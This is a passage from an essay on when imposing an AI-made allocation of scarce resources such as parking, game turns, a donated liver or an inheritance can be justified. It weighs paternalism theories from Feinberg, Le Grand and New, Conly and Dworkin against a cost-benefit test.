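This is close to Mill's position, in that a model may argue with people about their own good and may refuse to help them hurt others. It would rarely justify a model in overriding its user's informed choice for the user's own sake.

But these passages protect users, and the people whose parking is at stake may not be users. If a manager asks a model to assign the twelve colleagues' spaces, only the manager is a user. The model could fully respect the manager's autonomy while helping to impose a rota on everyone else. Whoever sets up the system also chooses its aim. In *Choose Your Agent*, the researchers gave the AI a "sole directive", to secure as much surplus as possible for the player it was helping. A player who cared more about an even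 split could edit the adviser's offers but could not change the ones the delegate sent.

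## When would the gains justify the loss of choice?

A manager who uses an AI model to impose a rota on twelve colleagues must be able to justify it. Philosophers and economists have proposed several tests for when it is right to override people's choices. They designed most of these tests for choices such as smoking, which mainly affect the person choosing, so the tests need some changes before they can apply to dividing scarce resources.

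### Voluntary choices and mistaken ones

Joel Feinberg's test is how voluntary the choice is. In a 1971 passage that Hausman quotes, Feinberg allows the state to stop people harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially non-voluntary, or when it must step in briefly to find out whether the conduct is voluntary. A choice may be less than fully voluntary because someone forced it, or because the chooser got a relevant fact wrong, reasoned badly or was too upset to think. As Arneson explains, Feinberg asks only that a choice be voluntary enough, and the standard is higher when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse. A colleague who gives up her parking space for a week in a fit of temper has chosen voluntarily enough. If she tries to give it up permanently in the same mood, the office should make her wait until she is calm and then respect her decision.

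The sliding scale is sensible, but it brings concern for people's welfare back into a test meant to keep it out, since the greater the harm, the easier it is to fault the choice. Sarah Conly, who defends coercive paternalism, objects that Feinberg ends up classing many ordinary choices as involuntary. She also doubts that anyone can say neutrally what counts as being informed. For example, a motorcyclist may know the risk of riding without a helmet and still not picture life after a serious injury. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, objects instead to Feinberg's refusal to count a person's own good as any reason for limiting that person's liberty. Grill argues that this would sometimes require us to let people unintentionally do severe harm.

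Julian Le Grand of the London School of Economics and the policy analyst Bill New argue in *Government Paternalism* (2015) that a government may replace someone's judgement only where the person's chosen means are failing to achieve the person's own ends and the government could do better. In a review of the book, *Paternalism Revisited*, Engelen (2018) adds that they would also weigh the gain in well-being against the loss of autonomy. Le Grand and New list four kinds of reasoning failure: limited technical ability, limited imagination or experience, limited willpower and limited objectivity. For example, a smoker who thinks that only other people get cancer shows limited objectivity.

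Ignorance is not on the list. In *Future Imperfect*, Le Grand (2018) considers Jane, who is 18 and wants to buy cigarettes. If she underestimates the risk, the government should tell her the true figure and leave the decision to her. It may do more if she knows the figure but can't imagine being 65 and seriously ill. By this distinction, much of the waste in the experiments doesn't justify taking away people's choice. A rota would help the players who collide in the button game, and disclosure might help the chip traders, but neither group has shown the kind of failure that Le Grand and New require.

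They also consider who gets caught up in a policy. According to a review from the Cato Institute, they think an intervention is easier to justify when

- people who reason badly gain a lot from it;
- people who reason well, but change their behaviour because of it, don't lose much;
- most of those who change their behaviour were reasoning badly;
- most of those who carry on as before were reasoning well.

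A tobacco tax or an annual smoking permit can sort people in this way, because determined smokers can pay the tax or fill in the form and keep smoking. Le Grand and New therefore prefer both to a ban. An imposed allocation doesn't sort people, and it binds even the colleagues who understood the old arrangement and had good reasons for liking it.

Engelen doubts that means and ends can be kept separate. A man who stays in bed and misses a job interview has let one goal override another that matters more to him, rather than choosing a poor means of finding work. Engelen would allow a paternalist to correct such goals by appeal to the person's deeper ones. That covers more cases, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever decides which goals are deeper. The Cato Institute's reviewer questions Le Grand and New's view that reasoning failures affect people who decide for themselves but not people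 who decide for others, which is part of why they trust officials. Language models decide for others and still fail in ways of their own. For example, their rankings of homeless households changed from one run to the next.

### Conly's case against autonomy

Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, goes further than Le Grand and New. She argues that respect for autonomy rests on a belief that people are good at working out how to reach their own goals, and that psychology has shown this belief to be false in many situations. If the person next to you is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and won't listen, you grab his arm. Conly thinks many ordinary choices are like that one. Education has not stopped people smoking or running up debts they can't repay. Nudges, in her view, combine "the worst of both worlds", because they manipulate people and still leave them free to ruin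 themselves. Nor can she find a natural boundary between voluntary and involuntary choices, or between discouraging an act and preventing it. What remains is to compare costs and benefits, and she sets four criteria for coercion:

1. The activity it prevents really does conflict with people's own long-term ends.
2. The measure works, both in stopping the activity and in producing the benefit. A ban on cupcakes would be pointless if everyone switched to layer cake.
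3. Its benefits exceed its costs, including the psychological ones.
4. It is the most efficient way to prevent the activity, with the largest margin of benefits over costs.

New York City's ban on trans fats in restaurants is her easiest case. The city first spent a year asking restaurants to stop using them, but the share that did use them stayed at about half. After the ban, it fell below 2 percent. Hardly anyone lost by it, since nobody has a particular taste for trans fats and other fats cook just as well. Dividing scarce things is rarely so painless, because somebody usually wants what the allocator takes away.

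The fourth criterion is weaker than it may look. Gerald Dworkin argued that if society can achieve its aim without restricting liberty, it must do so, even at great expense and inconvenience. Conly replies that gentler methods have drawbacks too, and that people might sometimes prefer a plain prohibition to constant hectoring. Likewise, a colleague who has sat through ten years of monthly arguments about parking may prefer an imposed rule.

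Dworkin raises several objections to Conly's *Against Autonomy* in his review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. The state may punish a reckless driver because he endangered other people, but Dworkin doubts that it should condemn and punish someone as a criminal for being imprudent about her own life. He accepts that this objection still leaves room for taxes and fines. He also objects that Conly treats liberty as something to promote, so that taking a little away can be worthwhile if it produces more of something good. Dworkin thinks liberty may instead be something to honour, much as we let people with poor political judgement keep their votes. He also denies that everybody ranks health first. Some patients refuse chemotherapy to stay fertile, and some pregnant women risk death for the chance of a healthy child. Medicine gives competent patients an absolute right to refuse treatment,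 even though some will choose badly, and Dworkin doesn't see how a theory that only adds up consequences can justify this.

Jennifer Denbow, reviewing the book in *Against autonomy* (2014), complains that Conly blames individual irrationality for harms that also come from businesses and social pressure. Denbow adds that experts' power over other people has often reinforced existing hierarchies. In the car park, an allocator trained on past awards could easily learn to favour seniority, and its decisions could then look like neutral expertise.

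Conly argues for coercion on the grounds that people reason badly. Because everyone shares this weakness, she says, it gives no group a reason to rule the rest, and she wants an elected government to make paternalistic laws. An advocate of AI could use her case for coercion to support rule by a system that didn't share the weakness, and her case against autocracy would no longer apply. Democratic control would then need another defence, such as people's claim to an equal say.

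### A test for imposed allocation

Thaddeus Pope, in a dissertation chapter defending some hard paternalism, also requires that a measure be likely to work, prevent more harm than it causes, and restrict people no more than necessary. These conditions and Conly's suggest a test that can be written as a sum. An imposed allocation passes if

*G* − *E* − *C* > *A*

*G* is the expected gain over the present division if the allocator works as intended. *E* is the expected loss from its errors, and *C* is the value of the choice that people lose. *A* is the gain from the best less restrictive alternative, minus the losses from its own errors and other drawbacks. Whoever compares these terms has to choose a standard first and measure all of them by it. Anyone who already counts having a say as part of people's welfare should subtract its loss only once.

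In the button game the standard can be average winnings. Five players who press four buttons at random win about $3.16 each per round, and turn-taking pays them $6, so *G* is $2.84. Suppose an AI system assigns the buttons, and in a fraction *f* of rounds it fails so badly that nobody wins. Then *E* is $6 × *f*. If the only alternative is to go on playing at random, *A* is zero, and imposition passes when

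*f* < (2.84 − *C*)/6

The limit is about 31 percent if having the choice is worth $1 a round, and about 14 percent if it is worth $2. One dollar is 17 percent of the $6 at stake, a little more than the 8 to 15 percent of expected winnings that people gave up to bet on themselves in the quiz experiment.

These limits depend on what happens when the system fails. If the players went back to random play, they would still win $3.16 in those rounds, so the acceptable failure rate would be about twice as high.

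| Value of choice per round | Highest failure rate if failures pay nothing | Highest failure rate if players fall back on random play |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 47% | just under 100% |
| $1 | 31% | 65% |
| $2 | 14% | 29% |
| $2.84 or more | never passes | never passes |

But if an alternative better than random play is available, the imposed allocation should be compared with that instead. A published rota that the players follow also pays $6 and leaves them free to press another button. *A* is then $2.84, and the imposed allocation fails the test however good it is, because even a flawless allocator that took away nothing of value would only equal the rota.

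The rota still involves some authority. *MAD Chairs* points out that somebody has to choose among possible rotations, decide who wins first and change the schedule when players join or leave. The five players could settle most of this once by drawing lots. A larger worry is that they might not keep to the rota. Suppose the allocator fails in 5 percent of rounds, with nobody winning, and choice is worth $1. The allocator is then worth $4.70 a round to each player. The rota does better unless the players abandon it for random play in more than about 46 percent of rounds. That is unlikely in a game where nobody gains by leaving a rota, but more likely in one like the DeepMind flower field, where players gained by acting selfishly.

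### What the sum leaves out

The test uses average winnings, so it ignores how they are divided among the players. If the same three of the five players always win, a pattern called caste, average winnings are already $6 and *G* is zero. The test then rejects compulsory turn-taking, even without counting errors or lost choice, although two players win nothing.

One way to justify imposing turn-taking is to give extra weight to the losers' money. If every player values choice at $1 and the allocator never fails, under turn-taking the winners lose $12 in income, the losers gain $12, and the group loses choice worth $5. Imposing it is then justified if each dollar the losers gain counts for more than about 1.42 of the winners' dollars. That weight is a judgement about fairness, which no calculation can supply. An employer could also enforce a rota drawn by lot without AI, with the same gain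 in fairness and less to go wrong.

Averaging can also obscure the losses of people who care unusually strongly about choosing. Suppose four players value choice at 25 cents a round and the fifth values it at $5, for an average of $1.20. An allocator that fails in 5 percent of rounds brings each player $2.54 more than random play, which is more than twice the average value of the lost choice. But after subtracting that loss for each player, the four are $2.29 better off and the fifth is $2.46 worse off. The four could compensate her by paying about 62 cents each. That would be fair if she would accept money for her choice, but offering compensation gives the others a reason to claim that they value choice at $5 too.

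Hausman makes the related point that coercion harms people for whom an after-dinner cigar really is worth a shorter life. Policies that let people choose for themselves avoid this harm, but they fail to help some people who would have benefited from compulsion.

Rights create a different difficulty, because some of them rule out options before any gains are compared. A surgeon may not take a healthy visitor's organs to save five patients, even though four more people would survive. A competent patient may refuse a transplant even if doctors are certain it would help. In the office, an allocator might raise the surplus by moving a disabled colleague's space to the far end of the car park because somebody else would pay more for it. The office should exclude that option from the start. People disagree about which rights work like this. Arneson would let a large enough gain override any of them,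 while Dworkin's example of refusing treatment suggests that at least one should hold even when overriding it would produce a greater total benefit.

### What strengthens or weakens the warrant

Higher stakes strengthen the case for imposition only up to a point, because the losses from errors grow too. If the prize in the button game rose from $10 to $1,000 and choice were still worth only $1, the allocator could fail in up to 47 percent of rounds instead of 31. A larger prize would not raise that limit further, since the players could always go back to random play. Large stakes make the loss of choice small by comparison, but they don't justify a bad allocator, and they increase the value of a good rota just as much.

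Urgency matters because people can't hold a vote or draw up a rota while an ambulance is waiting. But Feinberg's test permits only a temporary intervention while someone finds out whether a choice is voluntary, and a similar limit makes sense here. An emergency may justify letting an AI allocator decide until people have had time to meet, but no longer.

The case for handing the decision to AI is stronger where the people who stand to gain had no say in the old division. In a caste system, the losers can choose only how they lose, so they may give up nothing of value when that choice is taken away. If only the three winners lose a choice worth $1, the gains justify the loss when a dollar to the losers counts for more than $1.25 to the winners, instead of $1.42. Still, people who have never had a say may want one more than they want a better allocation, and an office that is already rewriting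 its rules could ask them which they prefer.

Prior consent changes the case more than any of these. On Feinberg's view, as Arneson sets it out, people may bind their future selves, so colleagues who all agree in January to accept the system's decisions for a year can't call it an imposition in March. Later approval doesn't have the same force. Feinberg would let young people smoke even if they know they will probably regret it at 60, because the present self has the right to decide. Hausman also distrusts later approval for practical reasons. People might have approved of whichever option someone steered them towards, and if they judge badly beforehand, it isn't obvious why they would judge well afterwards. A satisfaction survey would therefore be weak evidence if the allocator had spent five years shaping its users' preferences.

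Hypothetical consent is an intermediate case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a contractualist view on which interference is justified if everyone would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motives. For example, people who know that depression can distort judgement might agree in advance to short-term interventions against suicide. This reasoning is most convincing when nobody yet knows whether they will gain or lose. It is much less convincing when the eight seniors and four juniors already know their positions and somebody else announces what they would have agreed to. Even an accurate prediction of people's consent gives them no chance to refuse.

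The option to reverse a handover can be worth a lot when nobody knows how good the allocator is. Suppose it is equally likely to fail in 10 percent or in 50 percent of rounds, failures pay nothing, and choice is worth $1 a round. Compared with random play, the good version leaves each player $1.24 a round better off, and the bad one $1.16 worse off. Over 100 rounds, a permanent handover gains each player about $4 on average. If the players review the allocator after 20 rounds, they can nearly always tell which version they have. Dropping the bad one at that point raises the average gain to about $50. Le Grand and New recommend sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless the legislature renews it, as a check on paternalistic governments. A sunset clause would also suit an allocator, provided that people can still do the job themselves when the clause takes effect.

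A right to appeal reduces the harm from errors, but only if appeals reach someone who can find the errors and has the power to correct them. It does little for a colleague who objects to the aim. A right to leave can do more, particularly for people who value choice highly. If one of the five button players could withdraw for good, the other four would each have a button, and every round would pay $40 instead of $30. They could pay her the $3.16 she used to average and keep more than $9 each. This works only if the person who leaves gives up the shared resource.

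### A liver and an inheritance

Suppose several patients in different hospitals could use a donated liver that will last only hours outside the body. They can't meet to discuss who should get it, and some are too ill to take part anyway. None of them owns the liver or has ever had the power to decide who gets it. A system that allocates it therefore takes almost no choice from them, as long as each can refuse the offer, so *C* is close to zero.

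Suppose the standard is years of life, and the hospitals' present score adds an average of 8 years per liver. An AI system adds 10 years in nine cases out of ten and 3 in the tenth, when it picks badly, for an average of 9.3. If the present score is the best alternative, the AI system adds 1.3 more years per liver. But if researchers could use the same data to write a published formula that adds 9.2, the AI system's advantage would be only about five weeks. That is a small gain if patients and doctors lose the ability to check how patients were ranked.

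Doctors may have only a night to decide who gets a particular liver, but a health service has years to debate whether to favour the sickest patients or those who would gain most, and how far ahead to count the benefit. People can take part in that debate while they are healthy and don't know whether they will ever need a liver, which is about the best condition for hypothetical consent. Because a transplant cannot be reversed, an appeal afterwards comes too late for the patient who lost out. The safeguards have to come earlier, through tests on past cases, published criteria and a doctor with the authority to stop a plainly mistaken match.

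Nearly every consideration weighs against letting an AI decide for the brother and sister who are dividing a dead parent's belongings. They are both present and able to speak, nothing will spoil if they take another month, and who gives the piano to whom may matter more to them than its price. They also have good procedures available. Adjusted Winner, the points method for two people, gave each of them 70 points. Even a perfectly informed allocator could raise their combined total only from 140 to 145, by taking 10 points from the brother to give the sister 15. Imposing that division would be hard to defend if having a say were worth more than 5 points to the two of them together.

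One of them might still choose badly. If the brother signs away his share in the week of the funeral, Feinberg's test would support a delay until he can think clearly, but not letting a machine decide what he should have. Voluntary trades can also correct for changing tastes. Le Grand adapts an example from the economist Robert Sugden in which Jane inherits a crate of vintage wine that she doesn't want but will probably enjoy when she is older. Her father could forbid her to sell it, or he could buy it from her cheaply, store it for some years and offer it back at a somewhat higher price, with both free to refuse each trade.

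Handing the decision to AI could be easier to justify if the parent chose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a father who distrusts one child's judgement about money and leaves her share to a sibling to manage for her. She had no legal claim to the money, so it isn't clear that he has interfered with her autonomy. Similarly, a parent whose will appointed an AI system to divide the estate would be using a right that the system's designers lack. Without such a will, the strongest case for imposing an AI decision is a deadlock. If the brother and sister have argued for two years while the roof of the family house leaks, someone has to decide, and courts already settle disputes of this kind. An AI system might do it faster and more cheaply, but the siblings should first be given a deadline to agree.
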